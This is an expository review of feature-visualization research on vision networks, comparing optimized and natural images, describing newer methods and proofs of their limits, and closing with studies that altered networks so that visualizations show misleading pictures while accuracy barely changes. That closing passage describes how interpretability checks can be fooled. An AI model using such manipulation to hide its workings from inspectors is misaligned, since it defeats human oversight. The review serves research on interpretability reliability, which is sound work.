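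Of the six models, DINOv2, which was trained without labels, got the highest ratings for participants' confidence that they understood its features, but the lowest score when they had to point to those features in a new picture. Borowski and colleagues had earlier counted higher confidence as further evidence in favour of photographs. Given the DINOv2 result, confidence deserves less weight than accuracy.

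These tasks cannot show whether natural or optimized images are better evidence, because every participant saw both together. A participant who clicked in the right place may have relied on the optimized image, the photographs, or only the heatmaps, which nearly reveal the answer. The optimized image came from MACO, one of several newer visualization methods, some of which researchers have tested with people separately.

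The pointing task could be adapted fairly easily. One group of participants would see the photographs and another the optimized images, both without heatmaps. Participants would look for the relevant part of a picture, as in the occlusion task, but could choose any spot instead of one of two large squares. The description task would need more changes. It scores descriptions against crops from natural photographs, so someone who saw only optimized images and described them accurately would lose marks wherever the two kinds of evidence differ.

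## How networks process optimized images, and attempts to make the images more natural

People predict a unit's response less accurately from optimized images than from photographs. This could be because people have little practice interpreting optimized images, or because these images activate the unit in a way that no photograph does. Measurements inside networks help distinguish the two explanations because they don't depend on anyone's ability to interpret an image.

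### How far the activations exceed those of photographs

Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, compared optimized images with every photograph in a very large collection. They designed their method, XDream, for recordings from living brains, where nobody can compute a gradient, and tested it on artificial networks. A generator turns 20 random codes into images, and each image's score is the activation it produces in the chosen unit. A genetic algorithm then recombines and randomly alters the best codes to make 20 new ones. After 500 rounds, the network has processed 10,000 images.

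For one output unit of CaffeNet, an early image classifier, the best image from the last round of optimization produced an activation of 72.42, compared with 40.55 for the best of the 1,431,167 photographs in ImageNet. Xiao and Kreiman call an image that activates a unit more than every photograph does a super stimulus. They tried 100 units in each of four layers of seven networks and found super stimuli for the vast majority. The advantage over photographs was larger in the late layers than in the early layers or the output layer. For an output unit that detects loudspeakers, the best photograph showed a loudspeaker, while the optimized image had loudspeaker-like features but showed no realistic object.

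XDream searches only among pictures that its generator, trained on ImageNet, can produce. Even with this restriction, it beat the best photograph by a factor of 1.8. Borowski and colleagues found a tenfold gap without using a generator. The two ratios are not directly comparable, because the networks differ and Borowski and colleagues averaged over many top photographs instead of taking the single best.

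They also tested whether optimized images look strange because their activation is so extreme, by stopping the optimization once the activation matched that of the photographs. The resulting images had much less colour contrast, looked no more natural, and hardly resembled anything meaningful. An image can therefore activate a channel as strongly as the photographs that activate it most, even if a person recognizes almost nothing in it.

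### Comparing activations layer by layer

If an unrecognizable picture and a photograph of a cat both activate a "cat" unit, the network may have arrived at the two activations by different routes. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, devised a check for this. They reasoned that an image meant to explain how a network processes photographs should activate roughly the same units along the way as photographs do. The check has five steps:

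1. Choose a class, such as cats, and optimize images for the output unit of that class.
2. Run an optimized image and a photograph of a cat through the network, and record all the activations in each layer.
3. In each layer, rank the activations for each image from lowest to highest and correlate the two rankings (Spearman's rank correlation).
4. Do the same for pairs of photographs from the same class and for pairs from different classes.
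5. Use these two results as the ends of a scale.

If $r_{\text{opt}}$ is the average correlation between optimized images and photographs of their class, $r_{\text{same}}$ the average for two photographs of one class, and $r_{\text{diff}}$ the average for photographs of different classes, a layer's score is

$$S = \frac{r_{\text{opt}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

The score is 1 if an optimized cat image resembles cat photographs as closely as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them only as closely as airplane photographs do. As an invented example, if the correlation with cat photographs were 0.32 for the optimized image, 0.40 for other cat photographs and 0.30 for airplane photographs, the score would be 0.2.

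Geirhos and colleagues applied the check to Inception V1, the network used in most of the experiments with people. They chose output units because it is clear what these should respond to. They picked ten classes at random, optimized ten images for each, and left out photographs that the network misclassified. The network has 138 layers and sublayers, the largest with 802,816 activations. Comparing every pair of photographs would have taken about 1,800 years, so they used a sample.

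The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern. None of the three measures depends on the overall size of the activations, so the larger activations that optimized images produce cannot explain the low scores. The late rise is weaker evidence of similar processing than it seems, because the optimization directly raises the activation of the class's output unit, and the layers just before the output have to support that. Geirhos and colleagues add that similar activations in late layers don't prove that the network reached them by the same path.

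A reviewer asked whether any unusual image would fail in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recalculated the ends of the scale with two other collections of photographs. One has the same classes as ImageNet but lowers the accuracy of standard networks by 10 to 15 percentage points. The other, NINCO, contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class resembled each other much more than optimized images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the result.

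The control does not account for style. Both photographs in each of its pairs came from the same collection, whereas an optimized image and a photograph differ in style as well as content. Comparing photographs of cats with drawings or paintings of cats would be a closer parallel. If drawings also scored near 0 in the early and middle layers, the low scores would show mainly that the network processes different styles differently. Optimized images could still be informative, since people can learn a lot about cats from a drawing.

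The importance of the early layers is debatable. Their units respond to edges, colours and simple textures, and two photographs of cats are only slightly more alike in these than a photograph of a cat and one of an airplane. This difference in similarity is the denominator of the score, and because it is small in the early layers, a low score there is weak evidence. Geirhos and colleagues dropped the few layers where the difference was below 0.01, and they accept that an optimized image may have different low-level features from a photograph. But they argue that the similarity should appear in the middle and higher layers, where units respond to parts of objects, and that for much of this range it does not.

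They describe the check as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a visualization. It measures how closely a network's processing of an image resembles its processing of photographs, and an image can pass without isolating what the unit responds to. Suppose that every cow in the training data stands on grass and that a unit responds only to the grass. An optimized image of a realistic cow on grass would pass, but it would lead most people to call the unit a cow detector. Real photographs of the class score 1 by construction, and they can mislead in the same way.

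Even as a necessary condition, this test applies only to explanations of behaviour on photographs. An image that showed only a unit's true cause, such as a branch with no bird, sky or leaves, should score below 1 because photographs contain the rest of the scene. But that hardly explains a score of 0.

### Constraining the network or the image

One way to get more natural images is to change the network through adversarial training, which makes it less sensitive to the faint noise that gradient ascent tends to add. Geirhos and colleagues examined a ResNet-50 trained this way, with each pixel of its training images altered by at most 4/255 of the brightness range.

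The activation gap shrank, and for some units of this network a photograph even produced a slightly higher activation than the optimized image. But the optimized images remained easy to tell from photographs. A small classifier trained to recognize optimized images made for Inception V1 also recognized those made for the robust network, with 99.19% accuracy and no further training. This fits the earlier finding that, even for a robust network, people did far better with photographs. Adversarial training also doesn't help someone understand an existing network, because retraining changes the units.

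MACO, which produced the optimized images in the pointing task of Colin and colleagues, constrains the image without changing the network. It uses the fact that any image is a sum of striped waves, each with a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that images optimized for a vision transformer with the method of Olah and colleagues had far more energy in the fine waves than photographs do. They did not see this excess in older networks, which may be why the method worked well on those.

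They therefore fixed every magnitude at its average over ImageNet and optimized only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\big|\mathcal{F}(x)\big|$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ splits an image into waves and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ puts it back together. The fixed magnitudes are $r$, the phases are $\varphi$, and the unit's activation is $a$. The average over $\tau$ covers random crops and added noise, the only two transformations the method needs. Fel and colleagues optimized the phases because experiments on human vision had shown that people recognize objects mainly from phase. An optional transparency mask fades out the parts of the image that the optimization barely changed.

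Six other networks assigned the new images, which were made for one ResNet, to the intended class 82 to 97% of the time, compared with 20 to 64% for images made with the older method. This is good evidence that the images look like their classes, but weaker evidence about the ResNet itself, because any quirk it doesn't share with the other six would lower the score. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a visualization may have to look unnatural to reveal a spurious feature, and that their measures would then give it a lower score.

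They also tested MACO with 174 people, using the occlusion task from the previous section, in which participants judge which of two partly covered copies of a photograph activates a unit more. Participants did significantly better with MACO images than with images made by the older method, which did not help significantly more than no images. The transparency mask made no significant difference.

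No group in this experiment saw natural exemplars, so it cannot show whether MACO images help people as much as photographs would. The units also came from the output layer, where each unit stands for a class. A participant who recognizes a shark in the MACO image can choose the copy that leaves more of the shark visible. The task therefore partly tests whether people can name the class, which is easier than working out what an unknown unit in a middle layer responds to.

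### Using real photographs as the target

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) makes an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real photographs, instead of maximizing the activation. For a class unit, the reference photographs are random members of the class. For a unit inside the network, they are natural exemplars, the patches of training photographs that activate the unit most.

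For each channel, the program sorts the activations at all positions in the generated image from lowest to highest, does the same for the reference images, and averages the sorted lists of the references. If $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th lowest activation in the generated image and $\bar z_{(i)}$ is the reference average at the same rank, gradient descent reduces

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z_{(i)} - \bar z_{(i)}\big)^2$$

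summed over channels and layers, plus small penalties for grain and for extreme pixel values. Because sorting discards positions, the image doesn't have to copy the layout of any photograph. The loss does rise if the same eye or patch of fur appears all over the picture, a common fault of older methods, because a channel then has more high activations than it has on real photographs.

Matching everything in the reference images would also reproduce their backgrounds. For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit under study. They compute relevance by working backwards from the unit, dividing its activation among the earlier activations that produced it. In their example, an ear and the background both activated channels in an earlier layer, but only the ear was relevant to an ear-detecting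 unit. Weighting by relevance removed much of the background from the optimized image.

VITAL's images look far more like real objects. A ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's class images to the intended class, compared with 29.4% of MACO's, which often activated another class's unit more strongly. A separate CLIP model recognized 66.6% of VITAL's images, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. For one vision transformer, CLIP recognized VITAL's images slightly more often than photographs, 68.2% to 64.8%.

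Görgün and colleagues also had 58 people rate how well images matched a given word, rate how well images for inner units matched reference pictures, and describe class images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. In the second task, the reference pictures were the crops that activated the unit most, which is the kind of image VITAL had used as its target. A high rating there confirms that the method reproduces the look of natural exemplars, but cannot show that its images add anything to them. The free descriptions are better evidence because participants were not given an answer, but those images were again for classes rather than inner units.

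VITAL would probably also do well on Geirhos and colleagues' check, because it optimizes something close to what the check measures. A good score would therefore be weaker evidence than the same score from a method that doesn't optimize anything similar.

### A distribution of images in place of one

All these methods produce single images. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the right object is a whole distribution of images. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an image among natural images and $s(x)$ the feature's activation on it. They look for a distribution $q$ whose average activation is at least some level $m$ and which otherwise stays as close as possible to $p$. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

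$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \int q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,dx$$

Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier $\beta$ for the average activation and $\nu$ for the requirement that probabilities add up to 1, gives

$$\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} + 1 - \beta s(x) + \nu = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

If two images are equally common in nature, the one whose activation is one unit higher becomes $e^{\beta}$ times as likely as the other. Images are nearly ordinary when $\beta$ is small, and increasing it makes activations stronger but the images less natural.

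Zhou and colleagues use this formula to interpret the older approaches. Searching a dataset keeps every image whose activation is above a cutoff and discards the rest. Activation maximization finds the single image with the highest activation minus penalty, which can be very unlike a typical image because image space has so many dimensions. In a two-dimensional toy example with the average activation fixed at 6, the distribution with a cutoff was further from the natural one than theirs was (0.42 versus 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1). Their distribution is by definition the closest in KL divergence, so the main question is whether images drawn from it explain features well.

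Zhou and colleagues draw them with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes a little at each step. Their procedure, EnergyDPS, estimates the finished image at every step, runs that estimate through the network under study, and shifts the picture slightly in the direction that raises the feature's activation. The diffusion model supplies $p$ and the shift supplies $e^{\beta s}$.

They tested EnergyDPS on 100 features of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, using a variant of a sparse autoencoder. They tuned EnergyDPS, MACO and a method that works through text prompts until all three activated the features about as strongly as the top four ImageNet photographs did. This makes the comparison fairer than most because it removes the activation gap. Four people and two AI models then saw sets of four images without knowing which method had made them, wrote down what the images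 had in common, and rated how clear this was from 1 to 4. The people gave EnergyDPS an average of 2.92, MACO 1.92 and the prompt-based method 1.95. Both AI models also preferred EnergyDPS, and the raters' descriptions agreed slightly more for its images.

These ratings measure clarity. The raters did not have to predict a feature's activation on a new image, and they did not score the top four photographs, although Zhou and colleagues had already collected them. Four pictures with an obvious shared theme can still leave out part of what the feature responds to, or include something that has no effect on it.

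### Features inside an image generator

Natural exemplars are usually easy to interpret in image classifiers, but *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) reports a case in a diffusion model where they were not. The paper compares images optimized for SAE features of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates pictures from text, with dataset examples and the results of steering. In steering, a researcher adds a feature's direction to the model's internal state while it generates a picture and looks at how the picture changes. This shows what the feature does to the output, which may differ from what activates the feature.

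The researchers had to adapt the method because a diffusion model behaves differently at each stage of removing noise. They first found the stages at which a feature was most often among the 20 most active, then optimized separately for up to three of those stages. They optimized the model's compressed image code rather than pixels, and kept the code's values within the range that the model normally decodes. They started from a steered picture because every feature they tried from a random start while choosing settings ended in noise.

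For one feature, the optimized images showed delicate coloured strokes from the top left to the bottom right, at every stage and from every starting point. The dataset examples shared no object or texture, but their compositions followed the same diagonal. Steering gave greyish images with no consistent diagonal, so the strokes are unlikely to have come from the starting picture. Szokalski and Modrzejewski conclude that the feature responds to diagonal composition, and that this would not have been clear from the dataset examples alone.

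This is the best recent example of an optimized image suggesting an interpretation that a person might have missed, but the evidence is incomplete. The strongest optimized image activated the feature at 10.6, compared with 3 to 4 for ordinary pictures. However, no one tried to describe the dataset examples without having seen the strokes first. Diagonal strokes also appeared for another feature while the researchers were choosing their settings, so the method may tend to produce them. A simple test would be to mirror the dataset examples from left to right. This would reverse the diagonal but keep the objects and colours the same, so the activation should fall if the interpretation is right.

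In other cases, the dataset examples and the optimized images agreed. Optimizing for a second feature produced human figures at two of its three stages, and the feature's dataset examples contained human figures in various styles. At the third stage, the activation reached only 1.8 and the image looked like the steered starting picture. When the researchers optimized single channels instead of SAE features, the images were less coherent, even though their activations were also far above the normal range. All the comparisons come from one layer, and the researchers judged them by eye.

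### What comes from the unit and what from the prior

A *prior* here is anything that steers an optimized image towards looking natural, whether a penalty, fixed magnitudes, reference photographs or a generator. Fel and colleagues measured some of the drawbacks of priors by removing components of MACO one after another. They recorded how far the images were from real images of the class in a network's internal state, and how strongly they activated the class unit of a vision transformer.

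| Method | Distance from real images | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 572 | 5.12 |
| Without the transparency mask | 618 | 5.05 |
| Also without random crops | 680 | 8.18 |
| Also without added noise | 707 | 11.7 |
| Older method | 673 | 3.22 |
| Older method without transformations | 736 | 12.4 |

Within each method, less constrained images activate the unit more but look less natural. However, the complete version of MACO produces images that are closer to real ones and also activate the unit more than those from the older method with its usual transformations. A better prior can therefore improve the image without reducing activation.

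An experiment by Zhou and colleagues bears more directly on where the visible content comes from. They held a feature's activation nearly constant, between 16.1 and 17.7, while adding a second objective that pulled the image towards a fixed text description. As the measured match with the text rose from 4.2 to 40.8, the pictures changed greatly. They present this as a warning about mixing text into the search, but it applies to anything else that shapes the image, including their own diffusion model. Very different pictures can activate a feature about equally, and these other influences determine which of them the researcher sees.

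A natural-looking optimized image is still evidence, because the network did produce the measured activation on it, wherever its background came from. But like a photograph, it doesn't show which part of the picture was responsible. Olah and colleagues had recommended optimization because it adds only what raises the activation. Each step towards naturalness gives up some of that advantage, since a diffusion model trained on photographs of birds on branches will tend to draw the bird along with the branch. VITAL's relevance weights are meant to restore that advantage, but they depend on the relevance estimates being right.

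The invented unit from the first section gives heavy weight to a fine texture that is almost absent from photographs. Plain gradient ascent finds this texture, but a strong prior can hide it. VITAL would leave it out because the reference photographs lack it, and EnergyDPS would show it only if $\beta$ were large enough to overcome its rarity. The omission is harmless for predicting the unit's response to photographs, but it removes the most important fact for finding out how somebody could manipulate the network with an unusual image. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may miss such evidence.

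Natural-looking images can still expose mistakes that the network learned from ordinary photographs. For the pineapple class, VITAL's images suggested that one of the most relevant units responded to collections of fruit. Görgün and colleagues read this as a sign of overfitting, because many training photographs of pineapples also show other fruit. A natural prior leaves this sort of error visible because the error comes from a pattern in natural images. The top-ranked photographs might have revealed it just as well. None of the human studies of MACO, VITAL or EnergyDPS described here tested whether people learn more from these methods' images than from those photographs.

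Researchers could routinely check how much a prior contributes, with little extra work, by making images for several unrelated units from the same random noise. Whatever appears in all of them probably comes from the prior. While choosing their settings, Szokalski and Modrzejewski noticed a house-like shape in the steered picture for one channel, which could have been taken as an interpretation of that channel. They discarded it after finding the same shape in pictures for unrelated channels that had started from the same noise.

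## What the maximum of a function can and cannot tell

A better prior changes which image a researcher sees, but the image still comes from near the top of the unit's range. In the paper that introduced the layer-by-layer check, Geirhos and colleagues also asked how much anyone could infer from such an image if the optimization worked perfectly. A unit is a function of its input, and knowing where a function reaches its maximum generally tells you little about its values elsewhere. To make this precise, they treated understanding a unit as being able to predict its activation on an unseen input.

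### Predicting a unit from its extremes

Suppose an image is a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and a unit $f$ has activations between 0 and 1. Geirhos and colleagues model a visualization as the two images where the activation is lowest and highest, together with the activations themselves:

$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\; x_{\max},\; f_{\min},\; f_{\max})$$

This is generous to the method, because real gradient ascent can stop at a lower peak and publications often leave out the minimum.

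A *decoder* is any rule $D$, whether a formula or a person's judgement, that uses these four items to predict the activation on every possible input. Its error, $\lVert f - D(\Phi(f)) \rVert_\infty$, is the largest gap between the predicted and true activation on any input.

One simple decoder ignores the images and always predicts the activation halfway between the minimum and the maximum. No activation is further from this midpoint than half the range, which gives Proposition 1:

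$$\lVert f - D(\Phi(f)) \rVert_\infty \le \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

By this measure, looking at the images is worthwhile only if it leads to a smaller error.

### Two units with the same visualization

Take an image with a single pixel of brightness $x$, and two units whose activations follow straight lines between these points:

| Brightness $x$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
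| Low unit | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| High unit | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

The visualization is the same for both units, a black pixel with activation 0 and a white pixel with activation 1. But over the whole interval, the low unit's average activation is 0.14 and the high unit's is 0.86.

A decoder has the same information about both units, so it must make the same prediction $p$ for both at $x = 0.5$. The two errors, $|p - 0.1|$ and $|p - 0.9|$, add up to at least 0.8, so one of them is at least 0.4. Moving the flat stretches closer to 0 and 1 brings this lower bound as close to 0.5 as we like.

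Theorem 1 generalizes the example. For every decoder $D$ and every unit $f$, there is another unit $f'$ of the same kind, with the same visualization, for which

$$\lVert f' - D(\Phi(f')) \rVert_\infty \ge \frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}$$

So no decoder can guarantee a smaller error than guessing halfway between the function's minimum and maximum values. The proof uses a more extreme pair of functions. One stays at the minimum until halfway between $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$, then rises in a straight line. The other starts rising at $x_{\min}$ and reaches the maximum at the halfway point, where the two functions differ by the full range. Both functions are monotonic (they never change direction) and piecewise affine (they consist of straight pieces). A large enough neural network can reproduce any such function exactly, so the theorem also applies to neural networks.

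Theorem 2 is about an easier question, whether the activation on a new input is closer to the maximum or the minimum. At $x = 0.5$, the right answer is "minimum" for the low unit and "maximum" for the high unit, so any decoder gets one of them wrong. Again, for every non-constant unit, there is another unit with the same visualization on which the decoder fails.

Neither theorem implies that every prediction is wrong. A decoder may happen to predict a particular unit's behavior exactly, but the visualization can't show whether the researcher is studying that unit or one that has the same extremes but behaves differently.

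### Assumptions that would help

Geirhos and colleagues then asked what else a researcher would have to know about a unit. Their answers follow, roughly from the weakest assumption to the strongest.

| What the researcher knows about the unit | Do the extremes give its value elsewhere? | Do they show whether a value is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network | No | No |
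| It belongs to a network trained to minimize average error | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate $L$ (Lipschitz) | No | Only for small $L$ |
| It is piecewise affine | No | No |
| It is monotonic | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is affine, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The result for trained networks is limited because the proof uses training data chosen to suit the function. It shows that knowing a network was trained on some dataset is not enough, but knowing that the dataset was ImageNet might still help.

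A *convex* function never rises above the straight line between two points on its graph, which excludes the high unit in the example. For convex functions, Geirhos and colleagues prove an unavoidable error of only a quarter of the range, but the worst-case error is nearly twice that. The function $f(x) = x$ and a function that stays at 0 until $x = 0.9$ and then climbs in a straight line to 1 are both convex and have the same extremes. They differ by 0.9 at $x = 0.9$, so any decoder's estimate there is off by at least 0.45 for one of them. Convexity limits the average error more. Every convex function with these extremes lies between 0 and $x$, so guessing $x/2$ is wrong by at most a quarter on average.

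If a function is *Lipschitz* with constant $L$, changing every pixel by at most $t$ changes the activation by at most $Lt$. Suppose a one-pixel unit's activation rises from 0 at black ($x = 0$) to 1 at white ($x = 1$). If $L = 1$, the function must be a straight line. If $L = 1.5$, the activation at $x = 0.5$ could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, but above $x = 2/3$ it must be closer to the maximum than to the minimum. If $L$ is 2 or more, the pair of functions from the proof of Theorem 1 satisfies the Lipschitz condition, so knowing the extremes again guarantees nothing better than guessing an activation halfway between them.

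In real image networks, $L$ is probably far above that threshold. If changing each pixel by 4/255 can shift a unit by even a tenth of its range, then $L$ is at least 6.4 times the range. Geirhos and colleagues note that networks with a lower Lipschitz constant tend to resist adversarial examples better. This fits the earlier finding that optimized images helped people more with an adversarially trained network than with an ordinary one. Even the adversarially trained network, however, is unlikely to be smooth enough for a guarantee.

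### Why even a weighted sum can stay hidden

The negative answer for affine functions is more surprising, because an affine unit only multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Two such units with two pixels each are

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 0.9x_1 - 0.1x_2 + 0.1, \qquad g(x_1, x_2) = 0.1x_1 - 0.9x_2 + 0.9$$

Both $f$ and $g$ have their minimum of 0 at $(0, 1)$ and their maximum of 1 at $(1, 0)$. But $f$ is 0.9 at $(1, 1)$, while $g$ is 0.1. At the maximum, every pixel with a positive weight is 1 and every pixel with a negative weight is 0, so the maximum shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes. Similarly, the maximum of the invented unit in the first section doesn't show that most of the activation comes from the texture.

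Limiting the overall size of the image instead of each pixel would solve the problem for affine units. The image of a given size that maximizes the unit is then proportional to the weights, so a pixel with nine times the weight of another is nine times as far from zero. Erhan and colleagues used this kind of constraint in 2009. The gradient at any step of the optimization also contains all of an affine unit's weights. The theorems concern only the final images, so a researcher who records the optimization may know more than the model allows.

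Measuring the activation at one more point, such as $(1, 1)$, would also distinguish $f$ from $g$. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) extends this idea to fully connected networks with a known number of units in each layer and a smooth, strictly increasing activation function such as the sigmoid. For almost every such network, the activations of all hidden units on almost any large enough finite set of inputs determine every weight. The number of inputs needed is one more than the width of the widest layer before the output, counting the input as a layer. For a network that takes 224 × 224 colour images, that is at least 150,529 images.

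Undoing the first layer's activation function turns each activation into a weighted sum of the inputs, and enough of these sums give a system of linear equations whose only solution is the layer's weights. Once the first layer is known, its outputs serve as the inputs for solving the second. The result doesn't cover networks that replace negative values with zero, since that step cannot be undone. But it shows that ordinary inputs can reveal far more than extremes when the researcher knows the network's structure and records every unit.

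Even full knowledge of a network's weights may not settle how to explain it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a tiny network trained to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The paper tests two algorithms that the network might be using and finds 159 ways to match them perfectly to its internal activations, including matches for both algorithms. This is called a lack of identifiability, meaning that the evidence fits several answers equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) connects this problem to false discoveries, including plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

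### Why people still beat chance

Geirhos and colleagues argue that these theorems are consistent with the earlier experiments, in which optimized images did help people. People's guesses can happen to suit the units that researchers tested, they say, but an observer who does well on one unit would do badly on another with the same visualization.

This problem need not arise in practice, because the theorems show that a troublesome counterpart exists, but not that any trained network contains it. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, but point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. How often training produces them is an open problem.

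Participants in the experiments also had an easier task than the one the theorems address, because they only had to compare two photographs, usually from opposite ends of the unit's range. In the one-pixel example, someone comparing $x = 0.97$ with $x = 0.03$ would choose correctly for both units, because the low unit's activations there are 0.73 and 0.03 and the high unit's are 0.97 and 0.27. The two units differ most in the middle, and participants did much worse when researchers moved the test photographs away from the extremes. For any monotonic unit with one input, the extremes determine the order of every pair of inputs, apart from ties, even though both entries for monotonic units in the table are "No".

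People probably rely on several assumptions about networks and photographs. They expect two images that look alike to produce similar activations, which resembles the Lipschitz condition but measures distance by appearance instead of by pixel values. Adversarial examples violate this assumption, but the success of the automated similarity score suggests that it accounts for much of people's accuracy. People also expect a unit's activation to rise as an image shows more of some recognizable property, and they expect a network trained on photographs to respond to properties that photographs often contain.

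Geirhos and colleagues tested their theory's prediction that simpler units should be easier to understand. For each of 84 units in Inception V1, they started gradient ascent from 20 strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction between steps. If a unit were affine, the direction would not change. Units with smaller changes at the start were easier for people to interpret (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.001), but the correlation weakened when later steps were included. A second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, did not correlate with interpretability (0.02, p = 0.86). They call the evidence very preliminary, which seems right because only one of the two measures supported the prediction.

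### The same limit for the top nine photographs

The argument about extremes also applies to natural exemplars. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still behave very differently, even close to those points. If the top nine of 50,000 photographs all show dogs and have activations above 10, the other 49,991 could have any activations below 10. A unit with an activation of 9.8 on every cat would then have the same top nine as a unit with an activation of 0 on every cat.

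The top examples also can't show that a description is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that is active on pets, tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The dogs and the cat activate the unit, and they fit the description "animal" as well as they fit "pet". Only the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which don't activate it, show that "animal" is wrong. Checking only whether a description fits the top examples therefore favors broad descriptions.

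Some researchers sample from all the images above a cutoff instead of taking only those with the highest activations. Zhou and colleagues show that when strong activations are rare, most of these samples are only just above the cutoff. For example, if the number of images falls tenfold with each unit of activation, nine tenths of the images above any cutoff are within one unit of it. A small change in the cutoff can then replace many of the examples.

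### What a random sample guarantees

A random sample of natural inputs supports a much stronger conclusion than the top nine do. Turn a description into a rule that predicts, for each input, whether the unit will be active. Let $p$ be the share of all inputs in some distribution on which the rule is wrong, and $\hat p$ the share on which it is wrong in a sample of $n$ independent inputs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives

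$$P\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable risk $\delta$ and solving for the margin of error gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.043. If a description is wrong on 12% of 1,000 random photographs, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate on such photographs is between about 8% and 16%. A margin of one percentage point would require about 18,400 photographs. The bound holds for any unit, even one as irregular as the functions in Theorem 1. But the inputs must be independent, so 1,000 words from the same ten documents would not be enough.

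Choosing among many descriptions weakens the guarantee, because one may fit the sample by luck. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) correct for this by dividing $\delta$ by the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 inputs, the margin grows from 4.3 to 7.3 percentage points. Testing the chosen description on a fresh sample restores the smaller margin.

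They also measured how much labels depend on the sample by redrawing the test images 100 times and relabelling the units of a ResNet-50 each time. CLIP-Dissect, a widely used labelling method, gave a unit its most common label in only 67% of the runs on average.

A low error rate can be misleading when a unit is rarely active or a concept rarely appears. In one case that Yan and colleagues simulated, the unit is active on 5% of inputs and the concept appears in 0.1%. Using the concept to predict the unit is right 95% of the time, even though the concept is present in fewer than 2% of the inputs that activate the unit, because most of the correct predictions are for inputs where the concept is absent and the unit is inactive. To measure how often a description fits when the unit is active, a researcher can count only the inputs that activate it. If the unit is active on one in a thousand inputs,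 finding 1,000 of these takes about a million random inputs.

Random sampling can be expensive when people have to judge the inputs. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reduces the cost about thirtyfold with importance sampling, which shows people the most informative inputs more often but gives those inputs less weight, so that the estimate still applies to the whole distribution.

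The guarantee covers only the distribution that was sampled. A description that makes no mistakes on 1,000 random inputs could still be wrong on about 0.3% of that distribution, and there is no limit on how often it could be wrong on other inputs. For example, a random sample of photographs could confirm an accurate description of how the invented unit responds to eyes and fur, but its activation would still more than triple on an image with the texture at full strength.

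## Demonstrations that both kinds of evidence can be manipulated

According to the theorems in the previous section, two units can share the same extremes and behave differently everywhere else. Since 2023, several groups have deliberately altered trained networks to change what a researcher finds at the extreme while keeping behaviour on ordinary photographs roughly the same. Geirhos and colleagues call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. It is harder to check that the behaviour is unchanged than that the visualization has changed, and some of the demonstrations meet the unchanged-behaviour condition much better than others.

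### Changing the optimized image

Geirhos and colleagues altered two networks. In one, Inception V1, they added components that use a small classifier to treat optimized images and photographs differently. The classifier can tell the two apart 99.49% of the time. Every unit in the output layer then had another class's visualization. In another version, the visualizations showed unrelated pictures, such as the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.1% to 68.7% because the classifier occasionally mistook a photograph for an optimized image.

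The second alteration, to a middle layer of a ResNet-50, needed no classifier. It worked because optimized images activate units far more strongly than photographs do. Afterwards, all 512 units in the layer had nearly the same visualization, and the network's accuracy did not change. Starting the optimization from a photograph instead of random noise gave the same result.

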